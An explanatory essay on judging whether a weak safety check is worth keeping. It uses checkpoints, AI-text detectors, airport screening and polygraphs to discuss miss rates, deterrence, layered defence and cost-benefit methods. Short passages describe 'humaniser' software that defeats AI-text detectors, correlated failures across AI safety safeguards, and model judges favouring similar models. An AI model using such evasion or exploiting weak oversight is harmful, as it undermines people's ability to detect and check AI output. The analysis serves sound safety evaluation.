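# When to retire a safety check that mostly fails

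## What does it mean for a safety check to mostly fail?

A safety check is a test, inspection or review meant to prevent harm. Employers screen applicants, airports X-ray bags, websites review posts, and AI companies test new models before release. Some of these checks mostly fail, meaning they miss most of what they exist to catch. Polygraph screening and airport searches both have poor records, and both remain in use. Keeping them may be sensible, because a check that catches little can still deter people from trying. But it can also lead to false accusations or make the people who trust it less careful. The decision to keep or retire a check should therefore depend on more than the share of threats it catches.

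### The vocabulary

A sobriety checkpoint, where police stop cars to look for drunk drivers, illustrates most of the terms. It is a gate, meaning a safety check whose result determines whether something may go ahead, because drivers must pass it to drive on. A smoke alarm is a safety check but not a gate, because people don't need a result from it before they cook.

A check's miss rate is the share of real threats it lets through. Ferguson, Wells and Lund (1995) measured this at checkpoints in *The role of passive alcohol sensors in detecting alcohol-impaired drivers*. Officers following the standard procedure picked out 26% of drivers with a blood alcohol concentration between 0.05 and 0.10 percent, and 55% of drivers at 0.10 percent or more. The checkpoint therefore mostly failed to detect drivers in the lower range, with a miss rate of 74%, compared with 45% in the higher range.

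The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a check flags, as when a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything checked. A sobriety checkpoint outside a row of bars has a higher base rate at one in the morning than at breakfast time, even with the same officers and methods.

Deterrence covers the attempts that people never make because they fear getting caught. Sobriety checkpoints depend on it. According to CDC's *MV PICCS Intervention*, a guide from the American public health agency, their purpose is to raise the perceived chance of detection and punishment, and much of this effect comes from publicity. The guide cites an evaluation of seven American states. Deaths fell relative to neighbouring states in those with more enforcement and publicity, but not in those with less. So a checkpoint that misses three in four moderate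 drinkers can still save lives, but counting only arrests would not reveal this.

Displacement is harm that moves to another target, method or place because of the check. Car security offers clear examples, though it is a barrier and not strictly a check. After Britain began fitting steering locks to all new cars in 1971, the Home Office, the country's interior ministry, found that thieves took fewer of the protected cars and probably turned to older ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) measured displacement in Mexico, where Ford fitted a tracking device called Lojack to some new models in some states. Theft risk for those cars fell by 48%, but about 18% of that reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without the device.

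False reassurance occurs when people take less care elsewhere because they trust a pass more than it deserves. For example, a driver might ignore grinding brakes because the car passed its inspection last month.

Layered defence means using several checks in a row so that each catches some of what the others miss, such as a fence around a swimming pool, an alarm on the back door and an adult watching. How much each layer adds depends on whether the checks miss the same threats. Two checks that each miss half of all threats will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent. If both miss the same threats, the pair still misses half, and the second check adds expense without catching anything more.

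### Four ways to fail

Most people take a failing safety check to be one that misses real threats, as the checkpoint figures show. A check can also fail by flagging harmless cases, measuring the wrong thing, or no longer telling cases apart.

False alarms become a serious problem when a check runs at scale. In autumn 2024, Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin's detector, which estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Turnitin claims a false alarm rate of 1 to 2%. The university's vice provost, Davis (2026), estimated in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that even a 1% rate would have meant almost 1,485 wrongly flagged pieces. That figure is slightly too high, because a false alarm rate applies only to work that students wrote themselves. But even if AI had written half the work, the detector would have wrongly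 flagged more than 700 pieces at that rate.

A check that measures the wrong thing is harder to spot, because its results can look excellent. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and switched the full pollution controls on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The laboratory accurately measured the cars' emissions during the test, but the public needed to know their emissions in traffic.

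This can happen without anyone cheating. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword published research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 without adding material. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 80% of the results. Those flags may be fair as a judgment of who chose the words, but a university that wants to know who did the thinking learns little from them. Whether such polishing breaks a rule also varies from place to place.

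The remaining kind of failure often comes after a check has succeeded. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, used to grade seats and head restraints by simulating a 20 mph rear-end collision. Carmakers improved their designs, injury rates fell, and by 2022 virtually every car earned the top grade, so the institute dropped the test. Yet people in top-rated cars still got whiplash, as IIHS (2026) recounts, and insurance claims showed that some designs protected people better than others with the same grade. AI researchers call the equivalent point saturation, when all models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them.

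Most checks have a threshold, a score above which a case counts as suspicious. It matters which failure an institution has, because changing the threshold addresses only two of them, and no threshold would have helped the emissions laboratory. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate, a trade-off that BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, describes for detectors of AI text.

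### A miss rate depends on who is trying

Institutions often estimate a miss rate with covert tests, in which testers posing as ordinary users try to get a threat past the check. Airport security agencies do this with hidden weapons. Testers may know more than most offenders about how the check works and where it is weak, so a covert test can overstate how often those offenders get through. It can also understate how often determined offenders get through, because testers may have to follow a script and stop after a few attempts, while a determined offender can keep experimenting or buy a method from someone who has already done so.

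The miss rate of a good AI-text detector can be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly total, depending on how much trouble the writer takes to disguise the text. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, published a test of three commercial detectors on passages by current language models. When the models worked from a short, plain request, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the models first read five samples of a real author's work and imitated the style, the detectors missed between 30 and 53 of 297, or 10 to 18%. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humaniser", software that people buy to disguise AI text. The miss rate on recent abstracts rose from 13.5% to 96.6% for the detector Pangram, and from 38.4% to 96.1% for its rival GPTZero. They tried only one humaniser on one kind of writing, and did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made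 scientific sense, so a real cheat might have to accept worse writing to evade detection.

An institution therefore needs some idea of its own mix of offenders. In Karr and colleagues' figures, Pangram misses 13.5% of AI text that hasn't been through a humaniser and 96.6% of text that has. If one cheat in ten uses a humaniser, the detector misses about 22% of cheats overall (0.9 × 13.5% + 0.1 × 96.6%). If half of them do, it misses 55%. The miss rate could more than double without any change to the detector, just because more cheats learned about humanisers.

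The kinds of threats a check misses also matter, and an average miss rate doesn't show them. Police at a checkpoint catch a larger share of the drunkest drivers, who are the most dangerous, than of other drunk drivers. Text detectors, by contrast, do worst against the people who plan how to evade them.

### A worked example: OpenAI's text detector

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free tool that estimated whether an AI had written a given text. OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the tool correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI had already set the threshold to keep false alarms low. It called the tool very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and warned against using it as "a primary decision-making tool".

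Suppose a teacher has 1,000 texts, of which AI wrote 200. The tool flags 26% of the 200 AI texts (52) and 9% of the 800 human texts (72). AI wrote 52 of the 124 flagged texts, or 42%, so an accusation based on a flag alone would be wrong more often than right.

A pass is even less informative. The tool passes 876 texts, and 148 of them, or about 17%, are AI-written. Before the teacher ran the tool, any given text had a 20% chance of being AI-written, so a pass lowers that chance by only about three percentage points and gives the teacher little reason to relax.

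Overall accuracy, which vendors like to advertise, would not have exposed the problem. The tool gets 780 of the 1,000 texts right, but a tool that passed every text would get 800.

The same arithmetic works for any check. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The chance that a flagged case is a real threat is *b*(1 − *m*) divided by [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]. The chance that a passed case is a real threat is *bm* divided by [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]. Holding OpenAI's error rates fixed and changing only the base rate gives this:

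| Share of texts that AI wrote | Chance that a flagged text is AI-written | Chance that a passed text is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 4% |
| 20% | 42% | 17% |
| 50% | 74% | 45% |

The base rate matters just as much for better detectors. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), citing work by Bassett and colleagues, gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of AI text with a 1% false alarm rate. The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI. By the formula, the lower figure corresponds to a base rate of about 1% and the higher one to about 17%.

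Base rates can also change quickly. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays as AI-written in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. By 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Almost any flag from before ChatGPT must be a mistake, so the early cycles also show how often GPTZero raises false alarms. Misses are harder to count, and Isley and colleagues think the true share of applicants using AI is probably higher.

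OpenAI withdrew its AI-text detector on 20 July 2023, just under six months after launch, citing "its low rate of accuracy". Detectors have since improved a lot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that the best ones now catch about 97% of fully AI-written texts and flag at most one in 9,687 human ones. Commercial detectors still vary widely. In the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), five popular ones had miss rates from 0.3% to 99.6% and false alarm rates from 0.05% to 68.6%.

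### The choices open to an institution

An institution can reasonably keep a check that mostly fails as it is when deterrence, or the few real catches, outweigh the drawbacks. Well-publicised sobriety checkpoints are a plausible example.

One option is to repair the check. When Ferguson and colleagues gave officers sensors that pick up alcohol on a driver's breath, the share of moderate drinkers they detected rose from 26% to 39%, and the share of heavy drinkers rose from 55% to 71%. The officers still missed most of the moderate drinkers. Moving the threshold is the easiest repair, but it may achieve little. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent unaltered abstracts it flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%, while the share of AI rewrites it missed rose from 10.5% to 13.8%.

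A developer can narrow a check to the cases where it works. OpenAI recommended its tool for detecting AI-written text only for English. Since July 2024, Turnitin has withheld numerical AI-detection scores below 20%, because false alarms are more common in that range.

The institution can also keep using the check, but only as a signal, so that a flag prompts a closer look and doesn't decide the case. Turnitin tells customers not to punish a student on its score alone. Washington State had such a rule, but a third of its hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 still ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had brought only a detector result as evidence. A flag can also bias the review that follows. Mount Royal University warns that an instructor who has a flagged score is more likely to read ordinary formal prose as proof of misconduct.

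Replacing the check means building a different one for the same harm. To design its new whiplash test, the car-safety institute tested seats from 36 vehicles at three impact speeds and looked for the measurements that tracked real injury claims. Only 4 of the first 18 small SUVs earned the top grade, so the test distinguishes between cars again. The new test arrived in January 2026, more than three years after the old one ended.

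The last choice is to retire the check, which means no longer using its result in decisions. This is easiest when another layer already checks for the same problem. The institute also dropped its test of how well roofs withstand crushing. IIHS's *Roof strength* page explains that nearly all vehicles were earning the top grade and that an updated federal standard required something similar. OpenAI had no other layer in place when it took its detector down, only a promise of further research. Many universities kept using a competitor's product. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) included Turnitin's statement that 98% of its customers had adopted its detector.

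## How can the value of keeping a weak check be worked out?

The value of keeping a weak check is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it. A count of catches doesn't measure that difference, because it includes some threats that another layer would have stopped anyway and leaves out the people the check deterred.

### A formula and an example

The table lists what an institution would need to know about a check that guards a site against rare but costly attacks. The numbers are invented for illustration.

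| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | attempts a year if the check did not exist | 0.1 (one every ten years) |
| *L* | loss from each successful attempt | $1,000m |
| *e* | share of attempts that the other layers stop | 50% |
| *s* | share of the remainder that this check stops | 5% |
| *d* | share of attempts that the check deters | 0, then 30% |
| *r* | share of deterred attackers who go elsewhere | 50% |
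| *M* | expected loss from each displaced attempt | $400m |
| *c* | fall in *e* from false reassurance | 0, then 10 or 20 percentage points |
| *H* | yearly harm from the check's errors | left out for now |
| *K* | yearly running cost | left out for now |

Without the check, *a* attempts take place each year, a share 1 − *e* of them get past the other layers, and each success causes a loss of *L*. The expected annual loss is *aL*(1 − *e*).

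With the check, only *a*(1 − *d*) attempts take place. The other layers may have grown careless, so the share that gets past them is 1 − *e* + *c*, and the check then misses 1 − *s* of those. Some deterred attackers strike elsewhere, which adds *adrM*. Subtracting all the losses and costs with the check from the loss without it gives:

Yearly value = *aL*(1 − *e*) − *a*(1 − *d*)*L*(1 − *e* + *c*)(1 − *s*) − *adrM* − *H* − *K*

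In the example, the expected loss without the check is $50m a year. If the check detects but deters nobody, the loss falls to $47.5m, so detection alone is worth $2.5m a year before accounting for *H* and *K*. A check with even a modest staff could cost more than that.

Now suppose the check also deters 30% of attempts, and half of those attackers go elsewhere. The loss at the site falls to $33.25m and the displaced attacks cost $6m, so the check is now worth $10.75m, mostly because it deters attacks.

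False reassurance can reduce this value or make it negative. If the other layers stop 40% of attempts instead of 50% because their staff trust the check too much, the value falls to $4.1m. If they stop only 30%, it falls to minus $2.55m, and the institution would be safer without the check even if it cost nothing to run.

| Yearly value before *H* and *K* | *c* = 0 | *c* = 10 points | *c* = 20 points |
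|---|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | $2.5m | −$7.0m | −$16.5m |
| 30% deterred | $10.75m | $4.1m | −$2.55m |
| 50% deterred | $16.25m | $11.5m | $6.75m |

The check's own detection rate matters much less. In the middle case, worth $4.1m, doubling *s* from 5% to 10% adds only $2.1m. Without deterrence, a drop of 2.6 percentage points in the other layers' detection rate cancels everything the check catches. The result in this example therefore depends mainly on *d* and *c*, which are also the hardest to measure. A covert test measures detection, but it can't count attackers who were deterred, and it shows carelessness in other layers only if the testers look for it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its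 passenger security measures.

Displacement can also reduce the check's value. If every deterred attacker went elsewhere and did as much expected damage there ($500m an attempt), the check in the 30% row would be worth only $1.75m, assuming no false reassurance. That is less than the value of detection alone, because the diverted attackers no longer face a 5% chance of being stopped by this check. An institution that counted only its own losses would put the value at $16.75m, but a government responsible for both places should count the displaced attacks as well.

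The formula compares keeping the check with having nothing in its place, but an institution that drops a check can spend the savings elsewhere, so the fair comparison is with the best other use of the check's budget. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) applies this reasoning to "trusted traveller" schemes, which give lighter screening to passengers who have passed a background review. Terrorists might exploit such a scheme, but RAND found that overall security could still improve if the TSA used the savings to screen everyone else better.

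### Why overlap between layers matters

The detection rate in the formula, *s*, is the share of threats the check catches out of those the other layers miss. This can differ greatly from the share of all threats it would catch on its own. In the earlier example, two checks each miss half of all threats. If their misses are independent, *s* for the second check is 50%, and the pair catches 75% of threats. If both miss the same threats, *s* is zero, and the pair catches 50%. Testing the second check alone would give 50% in both cases, so to learn *s*, an institution has to test the check on threats that have already got past every other layer.

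Correlation between failures matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. So a safeguard that fails more often can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different conditions, as Dung and Mai argue about research priorities.

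The best technical argument for keeping a check with a poor record is that it may catch threats that nothing else catches. A check that catches 5% of threats, all of which the other layers would miss, adds more protection than one that catches 50%, all of which the other layers would have stopped anyway.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that there are many. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure failure rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, cites evidence from many pairs of models that more capable models make more correlated errors. It also notes that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. An AI developer that has one model check another may therefore get less protection than it would from the same number of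 independent checks.

The most detailed attempt to estimate the combined effect of several layers of security is Stewart and Mueller's *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (2018). It models 18 obstacles between a determined terrorist group and the destruction of an airliner, including intelligence work, the checkpoint, resistance from passengers, the chance that the bomb is a dud and the chance that the aircraft survives the blast. There was little data on most of these, so Stewart and Mueller turned verbal judgments into numbers, such as 25% for "probably not". They gave the checkpoint a 30% chance of stopping an attempt. They then multiplied the chances of getting past each obstacle and calculated that the system would defeat 93.1% of attempts.

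A much worse checkpoint barely changes that total. If it stops only 5% of attackers, the system defeats 90.6%, and if it stops none, 90.1%. The checkpoint's value is easier to see in the attacker's chance of success, which is 9.9% with a useless checkpoint, 9.4% with one that stops 5%, and 6.9% with one that stops 30%. The 30% checkpoint prevents three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while the 5% checkpoint prevents one in twenty.

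All of this assumes that the layers fail independently. Stewart and Mueller defend the assumption on two grounds: some layers plainly don't affect each other, such as sniffer dogs and air marshals, and doubling or halving the disruption rates has little effect on the total. The second argument holds better for a change in one layer than for a shared weakness that lowers several rates at once. When they halved the rates for every measure before boarding, the system's total fell to 85.6%, which more than doubled the attacker's chance of success, from 6.9% to 14.4%.

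Layers can also make each other less effective. In RAND's example, screening makes ordinary passengers agitated, which can hide the suspicious behaviour that checkpoint officers are looking for. Stewart and Mueller mention that passengers who know there is an air marshal aboard may be less willing to tackle a bomber themselves. Both effects would count towards *c* in the formula, although only the second involves anyone trusting a check too much. RAND also found that some layers reinforce each other.

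### The inspection game

The formula holds deterrence fixed, but offenders respond to their chance of being caught, and inspectors respond to how much offending there is. Game theorists study this interaction as the inspection game.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains this with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each inspection costs the operator €1.50 (again, invented numbers). A 5% chance of a €60 fine costs a fare dodger €3 per trip on average, the same as a ticket, so dodging is cheaper than buying a ticket if inspectors check fewer than 5% of passengers and more expensive if they check more. The operator recovers the cost of an inspection only if at least 2.5% of passengers are dodging. The only stable outcome is that inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers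 dodge, because then neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. In general, the stable inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the stable dodging rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine.

So a check can work as well as its budget allows even when some people still offend and inspectors miss most of the offences. The fines also don't measure how much good the inspections do, because if inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines.

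In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although the model predicts that they should break even. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. The actual inspection rate was roughly what the model recommends, but the habitual dodgers, who most needed checking, faced a lower one.

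In the classic version of the game, the equilibrium crime rate doesn't depend on the size of the penalty or on how much the criminal stands to gain, as *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains. A harsher penalty makes crime less attractive, inspectors respond by inspecting less, and crime returns to its earlier level. This doesn't happen in the fare example, because the operator keeps the fines, so a bigger fine makes inspecting more profitable. The paper argues that this paradox also disappears in a model of finite populations. It also doesn't arise when the law fixes an institution's inspection rate, because the inspectors can't ease off when penalties rise.

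Avenhaus also gives a rule for when a check that misses many violations can still deter them. In arms control, a state weighs what it would gain from an undetected violation against the sanction it would face if inspectors discovered it. Complying is the better choice if the miss rate is below the sanction divided by the sum of the sanction and the gain. If the sanction equals the gain, the miss rate must be below 50%. If the sanction is more than 19 times the gain, even a check that misses 95% of violations will deter the state.

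That encouraging result applies only to a check that stands alone. In the worked example, attackers already face a 50% chance that another layer will stop them, and the check raises it only to 52.5%. If failure is equally bad for an attacker whichever layer causes it, an attacker who knows the true odds will change plans because of this check only when the gain from success is between 1 and about 1.1 times the loss from failure. It would be strange if 30% of attackers fell in such a narrow range. A deterrence figure like 30% is believable only if attackers think the check is much better than it is, or have some special reason to fear it.

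This kind of deterrence depends on people not knowing how rarely anyone fails the check. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes this point about lie detector tests for government employees. An agency can deter some spies even with a threshold so lenient that almost nobody fails, but the effect would shrink considerably if people widely knew that nobody failed. The council thought some deterrence was likely but found strikingly little scientific evidence about what produces it.

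False alarms also weaken deterrence. In Avenhaus's model, someone who might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. The inspectors can still secure full compliance, but only by publicly committing to a check sensitive enough to make violation unattractive, and accepting the false alarms. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, call this leadership, because the inspector announces a strategy first and sticks to it. Publicity for sobriety checkpoints works in a similar way. An institution therefore can't freely adjust *H* and *d* in the formula, since a more lenient threshold that spares innocent people may also deter fewer guilty ones.

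### Net benefit: what a flag is worth

Doctors face a simpler version of the problem because a tumour doesn't respond to the chance of detection. They can ignore deterrence and displacement and concentrate on the two kinds of error. For this, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, which scores a test by its "net benefit". The user only has to judge how likely a disease must be before it is worth acting.

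Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of a doctor deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer is acting at a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. That ratio lets the doctor put both errors on one scale. With the symbols from the previous section (*b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate), the formula is:

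Net benefit = *b*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *b*)*f* × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the threshold, 1/9 for this doctor. The result is in true positives per person tested.

Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test that catches only 40% of dangerous cancers and wrongly flags 10% of men without one, in a group where 10% of men have such a cancer. Per 100 men, it finds 4 of the 10 cancers and causes 9 unnecessary biopsies. The doctor in the example considers 9 unnecessary biopsies as bad as one missed cancer, so the net benefit is 4 minus 1, or 3 per 100 men. Biopsying no one has a net benefit of zero, and so does biopsying everyone, because the 90 unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding all 10 cancers. The test is therefore worth using, even though it misses 60% of the cancers.

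A more worried doctor, with a threshold of 5%, should skip the test and biopsy everyone, which gives a net benefit of 5.3 per 100, compared with 3.5 with the test. A doctor with a threshold of 40% should biopsy nobody. The test helps only at thresholds between about 7%, the chance that a man who passes has cancer, and about 31%, the chance that a man who fails has it. Likewise, any check with a yes-or-no result can improve a decision only if a pass leaves the risk low enough to do nothing and a flag raises it high enough to act.

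In the earlier example, where AI wrote a fifth of the texts, a text flagged by OpenAI's detector had a 42% chance of being AI-written, and a text it passed had a 17% chance. A teacher who would have a quiet word with a student at 30% suspicion could use the detector. On its own, it wouldn't help a teacher deciding on expulsion, who would surely want to be more than 42% certain. Restricting a check to a less serious use can therefore make it worth keeping, even if its error rates stay the same.

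The method can also include the burden of testing. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people you would be willing to test, if the test were perfect, to find one real case. If the answer is 50, the burden of each test counts as one-fiftieth of a case, so testing 100 people subtracts 2 from the prostate test's net benefit, lowering it from 3 to 1.

Net benefit measures only part of a security check's value. It weighs the value of catches against the harm from false alarms (*H* in the yearly formula) for a given group of people, but it doesn't account for who stays away because of the check or whether guards elsewhere pay less attention.

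### Break-even analysis: working backwards from the cost

The expected number of attacks is often the biggest unknown. Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate it. The analyst fills in the other numbers and works out how many attacks there would have to be for the check's benefits to equal its costs. People can then judge whether that many attacks is plausible.

Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, applied the method to the scanners that the TSA was installing at American airports. They chose it because terrorists adapt, so the attack rate isn't stable the way a machine part's failure rate is. Their formula is a simpler version of the one above. It multiplies the probability of an otherwise successful attack by the loss and by the reduction in risk, then subtracts the cost.

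To estimate how much scanners reduce risk, they first calculated an attacker's chance of success without them. They assumed that each of ten security layers before boarding had a 10% chance of stopping the attacker, that passengers and crew had a 50% chance, that the bomb had a 25% chance of being a dud, and that the aircraft had a 25% chance of surviving an explosion. Together, these assumptions give the attacker a 9.8% chance of success. They then assumed that scanners would have a 50% chance of defeating the plot in each of three ways: stopping the bomber from boarding, forcing the use of a less reliable detonator, and forcing the use of a smaller bomb. That cuts the attacker's chance to 1.2%, a reduction of 8.6 percentage points. To allow for uncertainty, they used a range of 5 to 10 points.

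The scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year, and Stewart and Mueller estimate that a successful attack would cause a loss of between $2 billion and $50 billion. Using the average loss of $26 billion and the average risk reduction of 7.5%, the scanners break even if the chance of an otherwise successful attack is 61.5% each year, or more than one attack every two years. To be 90% sure that the scanners were worth the money, one would have to expect between about 1.6 and 3.3 such attacks a year. All of these would have to start at American airports, unlike the failed shoe and underwear bombings of 2001 and 2009.

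Most of the assumptions favour the scanners. Stewart and Mueller gave them three separate chances to defeat a plot, so they stop seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, far more than a weak check would. They also left out the burden on passengers, including the danger to people who drive to avoid airport security. Even when they doubled the largest possible loss to $100 billion, 90% confidence that the scanners were cost-effective still required 0.9 to 2.1 attacks a year. The method doesn't reject every security measure, since their earlier work had found reinforced cockpit doors very cost-effective.

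In their 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller evaluate a check that does perform poorly, the TSA's behaviour detection officers, who watched passengers for signs of stress or deception at a cost of $200 million a year. They assigned a quarter of that cost to stopping bombings and gave the officers a 1% chance of disrupting an attack, which reduces the overall risk by 0.07 percentage points. At 0.15 attempts a year and a loss of $25 billion, each dollar of that share produced about five cents of benefit. They counted the programme as cost-effective if its benefits were at least a third of its cost, a tolerance they adapted from British safety practice, and reported that it would meet this standard with one attack a year or with officers seven times as effective. For benefits to match costs in full, either the attack rate or the officers' effectiveness would have to rise about twentyfold.

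Stewart and Mueller based their attack rate of 0.15 on a period when checkpoints, officers and air marshals were already in place. If a check is the reason attacks are rare, that rate understates how many there would be without it. They tried to allow for this by assigning half of each measure's cost to deterrence and judging only the other half against disrupted attacks. This is reasonable if a measure deters about as well as it disrupts, as they believe, but it could badly undervalue a check that deters attackers well but rarely catches them.

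The method works for any unknown. In the invented example, with 30% deterrence, the check breaks even before counting *H* and *K* when false reassurance (*c*) reaches about 16 percentage points. A manager who can't measure false reassurance may still be confident that the other layers haven't gone from stopping 50% of attacks to stopping 34%. If deterrence is also unknown, the break-even level of deterrence depends on *c*. The check must deter at least 19% of attempts if *c* is 10 points, and at least 35% if *c* is 20.

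### Should anyone put all this on one scale?

The National Research Council's panel on polygraphs declined to recommend quantitative cost-benefit analysis for decisions about screening government employees, partly because the evidence behind many of the necessary estimates was weak. A more fundamental reason was that the council saw no scientific basis for comparing some of the costs and benefits "on a single numerical scale". Well-informed people could disagree about how to weigh morale at the national laboratories against a slightly better chance of catching a spy, or how much weight to give the unsettled possibility that polygraphs treat ethnic groups differently. A calculation that assigned a value to each of these would hide that disagreement.

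Break-even analysis is a good reply to the practical objection because it needs fewer estimates. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) uses the example, adapted from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, of a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of quantifiable costs. The analyst only has to decide whether the remaining costs are more than $5 million, without putting an exact figure on them. Sunstein writes in *Nonquantifiable* (2013) that the method is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the missing value. Without any bound, the analyst can't tell whether that value is above or below the break-even point.

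Break-even analysis is a weaker reply to the objection about values, because it can show how much a harm would have to count for to change the decision, but not how much it should count for. In the example with 30% deterrence and 10 points of false reassurance, the check is worth keeping if *H* and *K* together come to less than $4.1m a year. If *H* consists of loyal employees who lose their careers, someone still has to decide whether $4.1m is enough to justify that. Sunstein (2024) describes an American rule on rear visibility in cars that raised the same difficulty. The department responsible justified the rule partly by citing things it couldn't price, including the lifelong anguish of parents who reverse over their own children.

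The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The council made many calculations itself, including estimates of how many innocent employees a polygraph would flag for each spy it caught. It wanted officials to see those numbers in their own units and debate them openly, without using a formula to combine them. Stewart and Mueller accept that not every consideration can be quantified and that cost-benefit results shouldn't be the only basis for a public decision.

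Arithmetic helps more when people disagree about facts than when they disagree about what matters most. The dispute over body scanners is mostly about whether there would be an attack every two years without them. Someone who doubts Stewart and Mueller's answer can change an assumption and see whether the result still holds. With polygraph screening, two officials could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether to keep it, because one cares more about catching the spy and the other about protecting innocent employees.

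## What do false alarms and false passes cost? The polygraph record

A false alarm in polygraph screening can stall a loyal employee's career, while a false pass can leave a spy in place for years. The National Research Council weighed both errors in its 2003 review, which the US Energy Department requested because it was testing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies announced the review's conclusion that the government should not rely on polygraphs to find spies among its employees or applicants. Agencies still use polygraphs for screening, and since 2025 several have also used them to look for staff who talk to journalists.

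### How the test works

*Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), a briefing for Congress, describes how a polygraph records changes in the body. Rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen measure breathing, metal plates on two fingers measure sweat, and a cuff measures blood pressure and heart rate. The examiner asks yes-or-no questions, some about the suspected misconduct and others for comparison, and takes stronger reactions to the questions about misconduct as a sign of lying.

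Honest people react to polygraph tests too. In Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025), Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 of these tests, explains that the machine detects the body's response to a threat, which many things besides lying can set off. The examination also includes an interview before the recording and, usually, a chance for the person to discuss the results with the examiner afterwards.

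An examiner investigating a theft can ask about that theft, but screening involves no known offence, so the examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once complained to a spouse about a project may not know whether that counts. The National Research Council points out that two people who have committed the same minor infraction can interpret the question differently and react differently. The examiner often can't find out whether a "no" was true. With job applicants, the examiner also has to predict future spying from past conduct, such as drug use, and the council found no plausible theory connecting the two.

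### What the evidence could support

The National Research Council collected 217 reports of 194 studies of polygraph accuracy, and their quality varied greatly. Hardly any dealt with screening. According to Cumming, the council found only one field study relevant to testing job applicants, and it was flawed. The council therefore relied mainly on 57 studies of specific incidents, many of them laboratory experiments with mock crimes, and asked what they implied for screening.

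The National Research Council summarised the polygraph's accuracy with an index, *A*, which runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect test. *A* is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. Unlike a miss rate, it doesn't depend on where the examiner sets the threshold. The Council plotted 52 sets of laboratory data against curves with *A* values of 0.81 and 0.91. It concluded that chance and biased study designs were very unlikely to explain such results, so the polygraph does detect something.

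The National Research Council also concluded that the published accuracy figures were too high, even for tests about specific incidents. A volunteer in a mock crime has little to lose by failing. Studies of real cases often lack an independent record of who lied, and examiners may already know facts about the case that influence their judgment.

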